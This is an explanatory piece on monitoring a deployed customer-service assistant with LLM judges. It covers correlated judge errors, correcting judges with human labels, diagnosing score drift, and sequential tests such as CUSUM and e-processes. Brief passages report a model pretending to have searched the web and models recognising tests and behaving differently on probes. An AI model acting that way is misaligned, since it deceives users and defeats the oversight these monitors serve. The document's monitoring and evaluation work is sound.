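Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer for each of the 1,000 items. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel.

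Some items are hard enough that any group of judges would get them wrong together. Kohli accounted for this by grouping items by how much the humans disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement may be a poor guide to what is hard for a model. The cause of a shared error matters little to the shop, since a bad reply that both judges pass goes unnoticed either way.

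More capable judges share a larger proportion of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

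Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because when a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is scored as wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation among ten weaker judges barely changed. But for judges that err on only 8% of items, a few wrong labels could account for a large share of the errors.

Pairing a frontier model with a much weaker one can make their errors more independent. In the same tests, the error correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight judges was 0.07. However, the small judges were 66% accurate, so such a pair would agree on about 65% of cases, and most of the disagreements would be the weaker judge's mistakes. Asking one model several times doesn't produce independent errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations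 of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model. Mixing model families under one prompt didn't restore independence either.

Correlated verdicts, like correlated replies, also make evidence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues used samples of 100 items to test which of two sets of responses was better. They got a significant result in 79% of samples when they counted every judge's vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each item once.

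### Average the disagreement or investigate it?

When judges disagree about a reply, the operator can treat the difference as noise and take an average or a majority vote. This works well when the judges' errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Shared errors don't cancel, and more sophisticated voting schemes do little to correct them. Kohli tested methods that give more weight to reliable judges. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve by voting.

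The alternative is to treat disagreement as a sign that the reply is doubtful and send it to a person. Kohli's results give this some support. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. The panel was right on 72.0% of all items, so it must have been right on only about 63% of the items where the judges split. Disagreement does pick out harder cases, but the judges were still wrong on 9.1% of the items where they were unanimous, and independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together.

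Escalating disagreements catches fewer mistakes when judges share errors. Suppose both of the shop's judges are 90% accurate and staff review every reply on which they differ. With independent errors, staff would see 90% of the first judge's mistakes. With an error correlation of 0.56, they would see only 40%, because the second judge would make the same mistake in the other cases. The review queue would also shrink from 18% of replies to 8%, which the shop might misread as an improvement.

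*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes GOVLLM, an open-source system that monitors whether a language model complies with regulations such as the EU AI Act. Several judges give each output a compliance score from 0 to 1, and GOVLLM escalates the output to a human if the variance of those scores exceeds a threshold the operator sets. Dussert argues that such disagreement can mark a legal grey area, which a vote would hide.

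The argument is plausible, but Dussert doesn't test the rule. A test would need to check whether people find the high-variance outputs more doubtful than the rest. The paper does test the judges, using 49 cases that cover transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Each case came with four yes/no questions and annotated answers. Four small models answered the questions in the original order, in reverse and in a mixed order. The percentages below, which the paper calls agreement, are closer to accuracy because they give the share of answers that matched the annotations.

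| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Phi-4-mini seemed robust when the question order was reversed, but when the order was mixed, its score fell 11 points overall and 25 on privacy. This is a problem for the escalation rule, since two judges may disagree because of the prompt's layout and not because the law is unclear. Mistral 7B's overall score didn't change with the order, and its stated reasons nearly always matched its verdicts, but it was right only about half the time.

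With about ten cases per criterion, Dussert puts the margin of error on each criterion's result at 15 to 30 points, so the 25-point fall is suggestive at best. The judges were also far smaller than the models most companies would use. Averaging all four did no better than a typical judge (61.8%). Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it reached 72.6%, but Dussert chose those judges using the same 49 cases, which probably inflates the result.

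### Correcting a judge with human labels

Agreement between judges can't reveal how often they are wrong, but a modest number of human labels can. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. People label a sample of replies as good or bad, and the operator checks what share of the good ones the judge passes and what share of the bad ones it fails. Then:

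true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + share of bad replies failed − 1) ÷ (share of good replies passed + share of bad replies failed − 1)

For the judge that gets 90% of good replies and 90% of bad replies right, when 95% of replies are good, it passes 86% of all replies, and the formula gives (0.86 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8, or 0.95. When only 80% are good, it passes 74%, and the formula gives 0.80. The uncorrected pass rate fell by 12 points when the share of good replies fell by 15. The corrected rate also shows that failures rose from 5% to 20%, which kappa obscured in the earlier example.

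The labels also add uncertainty to the estimate. Suppose the shop corrects a month's 1,500 verdicts using 200 labelled replies, half good and half bad. If the true pass rate is 95%, the estimate's margin of error is about 7 percentage points. When most replies are good, the judge's mistakes on good replies affect the estimate most, so Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more good replies. With 172 good replies and 28 bad ones, the margin falls to about 6 points.

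An operator might get a more precise measure of quality by using human labels directly than by using them to correct a judge's scores. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. With the same number of labels, measuring quality directly was more precise for all seven judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge could be more precise. In monitoring, a judge also lets the operator reuse one set of labels every day, as long as the judge's error rates hold steady.

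The correction remains valid when the assistant's failure rate changes, but a simpler method that adds the average gap between human and judge verdicts to the judge's pass rate becomes inaccurate. If the shop measured that gap when 95% of replies were good, it would add 9 points. If the share of good replies then fell to 80%, the simpler method would report 83%. The gap depends on the mix of good and bad replies, whereas the judge's error rate on each kind may stay the same when the mix changes.

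But those error rates can change too. Suppose new weights reduce the share of good replies to 80% and make the bad ones more fluent, so that the judge catches only half of them. The judge now passes 82% of replies, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 90% good. The shop would see a fall of 5 points when the real fall is 15.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction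 divides by the denominator in the formula above, which is close to zero for a poor judge, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and checking whether they differ. Even when the check finds no clear difference, a correction shared by both models can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the check found no clear difference, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. A method that used separate labels for each model, and relied less on the judge when the judge was poor, did much better. It found no real difference in mathematics and correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but overstated its lead.

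After an update to the assistant's weights, the shop is comparing two models, even if the name stays the same. Labels from before the update may no longer describe the judge's errors, so staff have to label some of the new replies. A change of judge version takes less work, because the new judge can rescore an existing anchor set.

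## Which causes leave the same trace in both signals

An operator who sees the scores change has to work out the cause, and different causes can change them in the same way. The table below lists seven things that could happen at the shop, with the likely effect of each on the first judge's mean score, the variance of its scores, and the number of replies out of 50 on which the two judges agree.

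| Cause | Mean score | Score variance | Judge agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Up or down by about 0.02 | Up or down by about 20% | Up or down by about 2 replies |
| Uniform decline | Falls | Flat | Flat or falls |
| More erratic behaviour | Flat | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Severe fault in a few replies | Falls slightly | Rises | Flat |
| Harder requests | Falls | Could go either way | Usually falls |
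| Harsher judge | Falls | Flat | Falls if one judge changes, flat if both do |
| Failure that all judges overlook | Flat | Flat | Flat |

The figures for chance are standard errors, so all three measurements move by that much on ordinary days.

A uniform decline lowers the mean score without changing the variance. Agreement may stay the same, but it falls if many replies end up near the pass mark of 0.5, where small differences between the judges decide the verdict.

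More erratic behaviour can raise the score variance without changing the mean. Judges disagree more only if some of the worse replies are borderline.

A severe fault in a few replies shows up mainly in the variance. Both judges will usually fail a reply that bad, so they agree about as often as before.

Harder requests lower the mean score. They can raise or lower the variance, depending on the old and new mix, because variance is highest when easy and hard requests are evenly balanced. Judge agreement usually falls because the right answer to a refund dispute is more debatable than the right answer to "where is my parcel?"

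A harsher judge lowers the mean, but the variance barely changes if the judge takes about the same amount off every score. Agreement falls if the other judge hasn't changed. But stricter criteria for both judges may make both harsher, and they may agree as often as before. Li tested how a stricter prompt changed one judge's scores for the same replies. Its helpfulness scores fell by 0.15 on average, and only 45% of them matched the old scores exactly, but the correlation between old and new scores was 0.90, so the judge still ranked the replies in much the same order.

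A failure that all judges overlook moves nothing, because they score the bad replies like good ones and agree about them.

### Decline or harder requests

Suppose the mean score falls from 0.80 to 0.65 and the variance stays at 0.0225. The assistant may now score 0.15 lower on every kind of request. Or the assistant may be no worse, and refund disputes may have risen from 20% to 80% of requests, which would produce the same mean and variance.

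A fixed probe set can separate these explanations. If its scores hold steady while the live scores fall, the requests have probably become harder.

The shop can also split its live results by type of request. If parcel questions still average 0.85 and disputes still average 0.60, the new mix explains the fall. Often both the mix and the results within each type have changed, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a way to estimate how much each contributed. It compares the two periods on a mix of inputs that occurs in both to measure how much results changed on the same inputs, then attributes the rest of the fall to the change in inputs. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain disparities.

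How much of a drop in the mean is attributed to worse handling can depend on the mix of requests used. Suppose disputes rise to half of all requests and their average score falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The overall mean falls by 0.125, to 0.675. The assistant's worse handling of disputes lowers the mean by 0.05 under the new mix, but would have lowered it by only 0.02 under the old one. Each change makes the other's effect larger. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) also describes this problem. If the shop wants to know how much its current customers are losing, it should probably use the new mix.

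Splitting scores by type doesn't reveal changes in the mix of questions within a type. If customers stop asking simple tracking questions and start asking about parcels stuck in customs, the parcel average falls even though the assistant is no worse. The groups are also small. With ten disputes a day, the standard error of their average is about 0.035. Splitting can still reveal faults that don't show in an overall average. In Li's simulations, a monitor of overall scores never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, but one that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same judging budget.

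Another option is to replay old requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer OpenAI model write the next response, to forecast how often the new model would misbehave. The same method can also show whether an assistant has got worse.

Replay only works if the test setup matches the live service. In the study, GPT-5.4 sometimes used the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for this misbehaviour, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to mismatches like this between the simulation and the live service, rather than to changes in what users asked. Tools are particularly hard to reproduce. At the shop, a parcel that was in transit in March will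 have arrived by June, so the order lookup will return a different result. The shop can store the original result and supply it again, but then the replay can't reveal a fault in the lookup.

### A worse assistant or harsher judges

If both judges' averages fall by 0.10 and the judges still agree on 44 replies, either the assistant has got worse or both judges have become harsher. The shop can find out which by having today's judges rescore old replies. Stored replies don't change, so if a judge's average score for them falls by more than judge noise would explain, that judge has changed. With 50 stored replies and the judge noise assumed earlier, the average change has a standard error of about 0.012, so a shift of 0.05 would be easy to detect.

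Even if the judge has changed, the assistant may have changed too. When Li's method detects both kinds of drift close together, it reports only the judge's, because a changed judge can't be trusted to assess the system. The shop could instead subtract the judge's shift on stored replies from the fall in live scores, but the shift may be different on live replies. In Li's tests, the stricter prompt lowered coherence scores less than helpfulness scores, and slightly raised verbosity scores. On a set of summaries, it lowered the overall score by 0.23. The stored replies therefore need to resemble the live ones, and even then they may include too few examples of a topic on which the judge has changed.

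Stored replies can also go out of date. If the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 and updates the criteria, the judge will rightly mark down old replies that promise 30 days, and the shop might mistake the lower scores for harshness.

Checking version logs takes less work, but the shop's log won't include a supplier's unannounced changes. Practitioners also told Rao and colleagues that logging is difficult when a service runs across many separate systems.

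Even a logged change on the right date is fairly weak evidence that the change caused a shift in scores. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's releases. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but a change in scores just after a release could still easily have another cause.

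### Erratic replies or more varied requests

A more varied mix of requests can raise the score variance without changing the mean. Suppose disputes rise from 20% to 30% of the shop's requests, and another 25% are now simple questions about opening hours, on which the assistant averages 0.95. The mean stays at 0.80, but the variance rises by 39% if scores vary as much as before within each type. The variance would rise by the same amount if the assistant instead became more erratic and its run-to-run variance went from 0.0054 to about 0.014.

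Repeated runs on one input rule out a change in the mix of requests as the cause of variation, because every run uses the same request. Mustahsan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 runs per question for a stable estimate of consistency on structured tasks, and at least 32 on complex reasoning. A team that only wants to know whether its system's replies vary more than they did last month can pool results from many questions and run each one fewer times.

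Repeated runs don't reveal which part of the system is erratic. Mustahsan and colleagues counted a run as wrong if it hit a two-minute time limit, so an overloaded search tool would have looked the same as an inconsistent model. The shop also has to remeasure judge noise, which may have risen, and it learns nothing about questions it didn't repeat.

### Failures that no judge notices

Judges may all miss the same fault, such as a wrong returns deadline, more often than you would expect from their individual accuracy. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier judges and found that all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

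Adding a different kind of judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated nearly all of a specialised judge's confident errors, even when their instructions warned them about its suspected weaknesses. Studying the verdicts more closely cannot reveal shared errors either, because the same verdicts can be logically consistent with either independent or shared errors (*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, 2025).

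The shop therefore needs human labels for some of the replies that both judges passed, as well as for those on which they disagreed. The number of labels it needs depends on how common the fault is. If 4% of replies contain the fault, a random sample of 50 has an 87% chance of including at least one faulty reply. If 1% do, the chance is 40%, and staff would have to read about 300 replies to raise it to 95%.

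Staff can also miss the fault, especially if they too think the returns period is still 30 days. They should check replies against the current policy instead of judging them by whether they sound right. Rao and colleagues report that reliable labels for live systems are often late, expensive or unavailable, so most operators will probably have fewer than they need.

### Whether the assistant recognises a test

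A fixed probe set misses faults that only live traffic triggers, like the idle-session bug in Claude Code. It can also fail because the assistant recognises the probes as a test and behaves differently.

Many models can recognise tests when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked whether each was a test. Given one of each, the models could pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The transcripts of real use came from public sources, so the rates may differ on a company's own traffic.

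The study didn't examine whether models notice tests without being asked, or whether they act on what they notice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models distinguish tests without a direct question. It found that the internal activations of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, though this doesn't show that the models use the difference. If they did, test results could stop being a guide to behaviour in deployment, as the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns.

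Test questions are often easy to recognise from their format. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, relying largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists another way models can recognise tests, which is remembering well-known questions from their training data. The shop should therefore copy its probes from real customer requests and avoid public benchmarks. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests at most 2.6 times as often as live ones.

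Recognising probes as tests matters less for monitoring than for a one-off test, because the shop compares today's probe scores with earlier ones. If the assistant has always answered probes a little more carefully, a decline will still show up. The risk is greater after an update. In *EvalDetectBench*, the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models was that company's best at recognising tests. If a new version starts to recognise the shop's probes and answers them more carefully, probe scores could hold steady while customers get worse replies. A growing gap between probe scores and live scores for the same type of request would be a warning sign.

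### A worked diagnosis

One Monday, the first judge's mean falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The variance is 0.023, about the same as usual, and the judges agree on 36 replies instead of 44. The first judge fails 15 replies, up from 7, while the second judge still fails 7.

The fall in the mean is nearly five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. A severe fault in a few replies would have raised the variance. The remaining candidates are a uniform decline, harder requests and a harsher first judge. The second judge's steady pass rate suggests that the first judge became harsher, but doesn't prove it. For example, new weights might have made the assistant's replies shorter, and perhaps only the first judge gives shorter replies lower scores.

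The shop takes 200 replies that averaged 0.80 in its baseline month and rescores them with today's version of the first judge. The same replies now average 0.71, so the judge has become harsher by about 0.09.

The shop then sends the 200 original requests to today's assistant, along with the stored results of any order lookups. Today's first judge scores the new replies, which average 0.705. With the same requests and the same judge, the assistant's score has fallen by only 0.005, less than the standard error of about 0.01. Noise could hide a real decline of 0.02 but not one of 0.10. The remaining 0.005 difference between 0.705 and Monday's live average of 0.70 might come from harder requests or from chance.

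The judge therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall. The shop should leave the assistant unchanged, find out what changed in the judge, and rescore the baseline before comparing live scores with it again. If the old replies had still averaged 0.80 and the new ones 0.70, the assistant would have been the cause. If both had averaged 0.80, the shop would have had to look at what its customers were asking.

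## Sequential tests: deciding when a movement is more than chance

The fall in the worked diagnosis was nearly five standard errors, so the shop hardly needed a statistical test to notice it. Most changes are smaller. The shop also checks its scores every day, which makes it more likely that a random movement will eventually look like a fault.

### The cost of checking every day

Suppose the shop tests each morning whether the previous day's mean is below the baseline, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The standard error of a daily mean is 0.021, so the alarm goes off when the mean is below 0.765. A healthy assistant has a 95% chance of passing one test but only a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of passing thirty independent tests, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79%. A rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary test on each new window, has the same problem.

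glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python package, simulates a support assistant that hallucinates in 28% of conversations, week after week. The limit is 30%. A new confidence interval each week, based on 100 judged conversations and 20 human reviews, raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

If the shop planned exactly thirty tests, it could divide the 5% among them, a method called a Bonferroni correction. The alarm level would drop to 0.738, and the risk for the whole month would be at most 5%. But monitoring has no planned end. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, divided a fixed total error probability among an endless series of tests. When they halved the error probability allowed at each test, their estimates stopped getting more precise as data accumulated. Reducing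 it more slowly worked better, but was still less precise than a method designed for continuous checking.

Three quantities describe how well a monitor works. The false alarm rate is the chance, over a stated period, that it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The average run length is the average number of checks before a false alarm. Some authors call the reciprocal of this number the false alarm rate. The detection delay is the number of scored outputs between a change and the alarm.

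A test that raises fewer false alarms takes longer to detect a real fall. The daily 5% test has an average run length of 20 days and detects a lasting fall of 0.03 after about 120 replies. If the shop waits for a fall of three standard errors, the average run length rises to about 740 days, but the same fall takes nearly 900 replies to detect.

### Four charts on the same ten days

Much of that delay comes from judging each day on its own. Suppose the shop's assistant gets worse on day 4 and its average score falls from 0.80 to about 0.77. The table shows ten daily means and three running statistics calculated from them.

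| Day | Daily mean | Moving average | Cumulative sum | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.802 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.796 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.789 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.785 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.778 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.778 | 0.110 | 0.097 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.777 | 0.130 | 0.112 |
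| 10 | 0.76 | 0.773 | 0.160 | 0.137 |

A three-sigma control chart uses only the daily means and raises an alarm when one falls more than three standard errors below the baseline, which here is below 0.736. No daily mean comes close to that threshold, so the chart misses the decline.

An exponentially weighted moving average gives recent days more weight but doesn't forget earlier ones. Each day's value is 20% of the new daily mean plus 80% of the previous value:

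z_t = 0.2 × x_t + 0.8 × z_(t−1)

This average varies only a third as much as the daily means, so the alarm level can be much closer to the baseline. A level of 0.780 gives roughly the same average run length as the three-sigma chart, and the alarm comes on day 7.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up each day's shortfall from the baseline after subtracting an allowance k:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (baseline − x_t) − k)

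The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the floor at zero stops good days from offsetting a later decline. Operators commonly set k to half the fall they want to detect, so 0.01 suits a fall of 0.02. On day 5, for example, the shortfall is 0.04, so the sum rises by 0.03. With an alarm level of five standard errors, or 0.106, the alarm comes on day 8.

Page-Hinkley is a CUSUM that replaces the fixed baseline with the mean of all the data so far. If that mean includes the thirty baseline days, it raises an alarm on day 9 at the same alarm level. An operator can also use it without a baseline, but this is risky. If the shop started it on day 1 with no history, the running mean would fall along with the scores and the statistic would never exceed 0.048.

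The moving average beat the CUSUM by a day here, but their average delays are similar. Both are much faster than the three-sigma chart at finding small, lasting changes. These are the average delays if the daily means are independent and normally distributed, with both methods set to an average run length of about 740 days:

| Lasting fall in the mean | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 175 days | 38 days |
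| 0.02 | 50 days | 11 days |
| 0.03 | 18 days | 6 days |
| 0.06 | 2.3 days | 2.7 days |
| 0.10 | 1.0 days | 1.8 days |

The three-sigma chart detects large falls slightly faster than a CUSUM and is the better choice for a severe fault that lasts only a day. Many operators run both. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that if the operator knows the distribution of scores before and after the change, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than a CUSUM. In practice, nobody knows the distribution after the change in advance.

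### Charts for variance and agreement

The same charts work for variance. The shop's daily variance is normally 0.0225 with a standard error of about 0.0045, so the upper three-sigma limit is 0.036. A CUSUM for variance adds up the excess instead of the shortfall:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (variance on day t − baseline variance) − k)

If half the replies gained 0.10 and half lost 0.10, a three-sigma chart of the variance would raise an alarm after about four days. For a smaller increase, such as a doubling of the assistant's run-to-run variance, the CUSUM is again the better choice.

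Variance charts raise more false alarms than the three-sigma rule implies, because sample variances have a long upper tail. Even with normally distributed scores, the shop would get a false alarm about every 220 days instead of every 740. The shop should therefore set the limit from the variances on its baseline days.

The shop can also chart judge agreement. Its judges normally agree on 44 of 50 replies, with a standard error of about 2.3, so the lower limit is 37. The 36 agreements in the worked diagnosis would have raised an alarm.

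### Betting against "nothing has changed"

The average run lengths above depend on assumptions about the distribution of scores. E-processes, a newer kind of monitor, need fewer assumptions and let the operator check after every reply.

An e-process works like a series of bets. The shop starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the next reply will score below the baseline. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give a formula for scores between 0 and 1. For a monitor that looks for a fall, it becomes:

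new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (baseline − score))

The stake, λ, controls how much the shop risks on each reply. With a baseline of 0.80, it must be less than 5, because at 5 a single perfect reply would wipe out the capital. Suppose the shop sets λ to 2 and a serious fault has just started:

| Reply | Score | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
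| 3 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 2.59 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 5.70 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 1.90 | 10.83 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 22.75 |

For a false alarm rate α of 5%, the shop raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, or 20, which takes eight replies in this example.

If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average. If many shops with healthy assistants each stop betting when their capital reaches 20, their average capital can't exceed 1. At most one shop in twenty can therefore reach 20, because any more would push the average above 1 on their own. Ville's inequality generalizes this: if nothing has changed, the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This limit holds however often the shop checks and whenever it stops.

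The stake may depend on earlier scores but not on the one the shop is about to see. The guarantee also requires that, while the assistant is healthy, the expected next score, given all the earlier ones, is no lower than the baseline. If the true healthy mean is 0.79 and the shop sets the baseline at 0.80, a well-chosen stake will take the capital to 20 in about 27 days even though nothing has changed. The scores needn't be normally distributed or have a constant variance.

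The best stake depends on the size of the fall. For a fall of 0.10, it is about 3, and the capital reaches 20 after about 20 replies. For a fall of 0.03, it is about 1.3, and the capital takes about 150 replies to reach 20. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is shorter for larger harmful changes. Since nobody knows the size of the fall in advance, an operator can split the capital among several stakes. The review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes this approach.

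### Changes that come late

A simple e-process is poor at detecting changes that happen long after it starts. With a stake of 2, a day of 50 healthy replies typically reduces the capital from 1 to about 0.1, and ten such days leave almost nothing. If a fault began on day 11, the capital would have to recover from all of those losses before the alarm could go off.

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet at every reply. If the capital has dropped below 1, their CUSUM version resets it to 1 before the next bet. Another version adds 1 to the capital before every bet and detects a change sooner at the same alarm level.

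However, the guarantee is weaker. An alarm level of 1/α now guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, instead of limiting the chance of ever having a false alarm to α. At a level of 20, the shop would be guaranteed an average of only 20 replies between false alarms, which is less than half a day. To guarantee 740 days, it would need a level of 37,000. The true average run length may be much longer, particularly for the CUSUM version, but an operator needs a good model of healthy scores or a long history of them to tell how much longer.

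### Correcting a cheap judge with a few labels

All of these monitors would also raise an alarm if only the judge had become harsher. Prediction-powered monitoring guards against this by having a cheap judge score many replies and a person score a small random sample. The sample measures the judge's current error:

estimated quality = judge's mean on the unread replies + (staff mean − judge's mean on the replies staff read)

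If the judge averages 0.80 on the unread replies and 0.82 on the sample, and staff average 0.76 on the same sample, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74. The gap between human and judge scores can change, so the monitor measures it again at each step.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this estimate with a bound that remains valid under continuous checking. The method tracks the failure rate averaged since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the baseline failure rate plus a tolerance. The false alarm rate stays below a chosen level however bad the judge is, because a bad judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

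A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Zhang and colleagues weight the judge's scores by how well they have recently tracked the true ones. Their formulas imply that, with 15 unlabelled items for each labelled one, the judge reduces the variance of the estimate by 46% if its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the true ones, and by 23% if the correlation is 0.5.

In a test of the method, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, answered one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions from standard benchmarks at each step. From step 200, the test also included harder questions, and the average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the labels.

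That saves 30 labels out of about 330 after the change, but requires thousands of judge calls. The saving depended on the judge. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of the five judges and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. When the judge's weight was fixed instead of adapting to its recent performance, the alarm with the weakest judge came at step 528, hardly better than with no judge.

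In an image-recognition test, noise gradually increased until the failure rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the extra predictions and step 800 with labels only. A method that used no labels didn't raise an alarm during the test.

The guarantee also held in a simulation without a harmful change, where the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. But the main experiments allowed a false alarm rate of 25%, which is high for a live service, and a stricter setting would lengthen every delay. The language-model test also changed the questions while keeping the model the same. An alarm shows that more answers are failing, which either system drift or input drift could cause.

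Adding the correction can produce an estimate below 0 or above 1, so the bound has to allow for this wider range. According to Zhang and colleagues, using the extra predictions is faster than using labels alone only if the judge reduces the variance enough to offset the wider range.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the same correction to e-processes. They monitored a model that identifies types of forest cover, and collected true labels for only about 0.5% of its predictions. When they made the data worse over time, their method detected the harm much sooner than a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor that used the predictions without correction was faster still, but it raised the alarm before the failure rate had passed the limit. An operator who relies on an uncorrected judge risks the same kind of false alarm.

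With so few labels, the monitor also has to make small bets, because each label has to correct for about 200 predictions. If the permitted failure rate is 20%, their formula limits the stake to about 0.1% of its usual maximum. Detecting a rise to 40% would then take about 3,000 replies, even with a perfect judge. That is reasonable for a service that handles thousands of requests a day, but the shop, with 50 replies a day, would need two months.

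Averaging over the whole period since monitoring began also delays alarms, because earlier good results dilute a recent decline. In glide's second simulation, the hallucination rate starts to rise after week 15, but the prediction-powered monitor doesn't raise its alarm until week 38. By then the weekly rate is about 55%, while the average since the start is only 36%. The alarm comes this late even though the monitor's confidence level is just 70%, which permits a false alarm rate of 30%. An operator can reduce the dilution by restarting the monitor regularly, but each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm.

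### When the guarantees fail

Setting the baseline from too few scores is probably the easiest mistake to make. The shop's 1,500 baseline scores give a standard error of 0.004 for the mean. If the baseline is too high by that amount, the CUSUM's average run length drops from about 740 days to 180. With only 300 scores, a baseline one standard error too high would reduce it to about 50 days, because the error would take up most of the daily allowance.

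Podkopaev and Ramdas protect against this by comparing new results with an upper bound on the baseline failure rate, not with the estimate itself. In their simulations, 1,000 baseline results put the bound about 0.025 above the estimate. With a tolerance of 0.05, the monitor raised an alarm only when there was strong evidence that the failure rate had risen about 0.075 above the estimate. This prevents false alarms, but the monitor also misses smaller increases.

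Correlated scores cause false alarms too. If the 50 daily replies come from ten conversations and carry only as much information as 17 independent ones, the true standard error of the daily mean is 0.037 instead of 0.021. The three-sigma limit is then only 1.7 standard errors from the baseline, and false alarms occur about once every 24 days. Correlation also affects e-processes, because after one bad reply in a conversation, the expected score of the next is below the baseline. The shop could sample one reply per conversation, or treat each conversation's average as a single score. If bad days also tend to follow one another, a CUSUM will add them up as if they were separate evidence.

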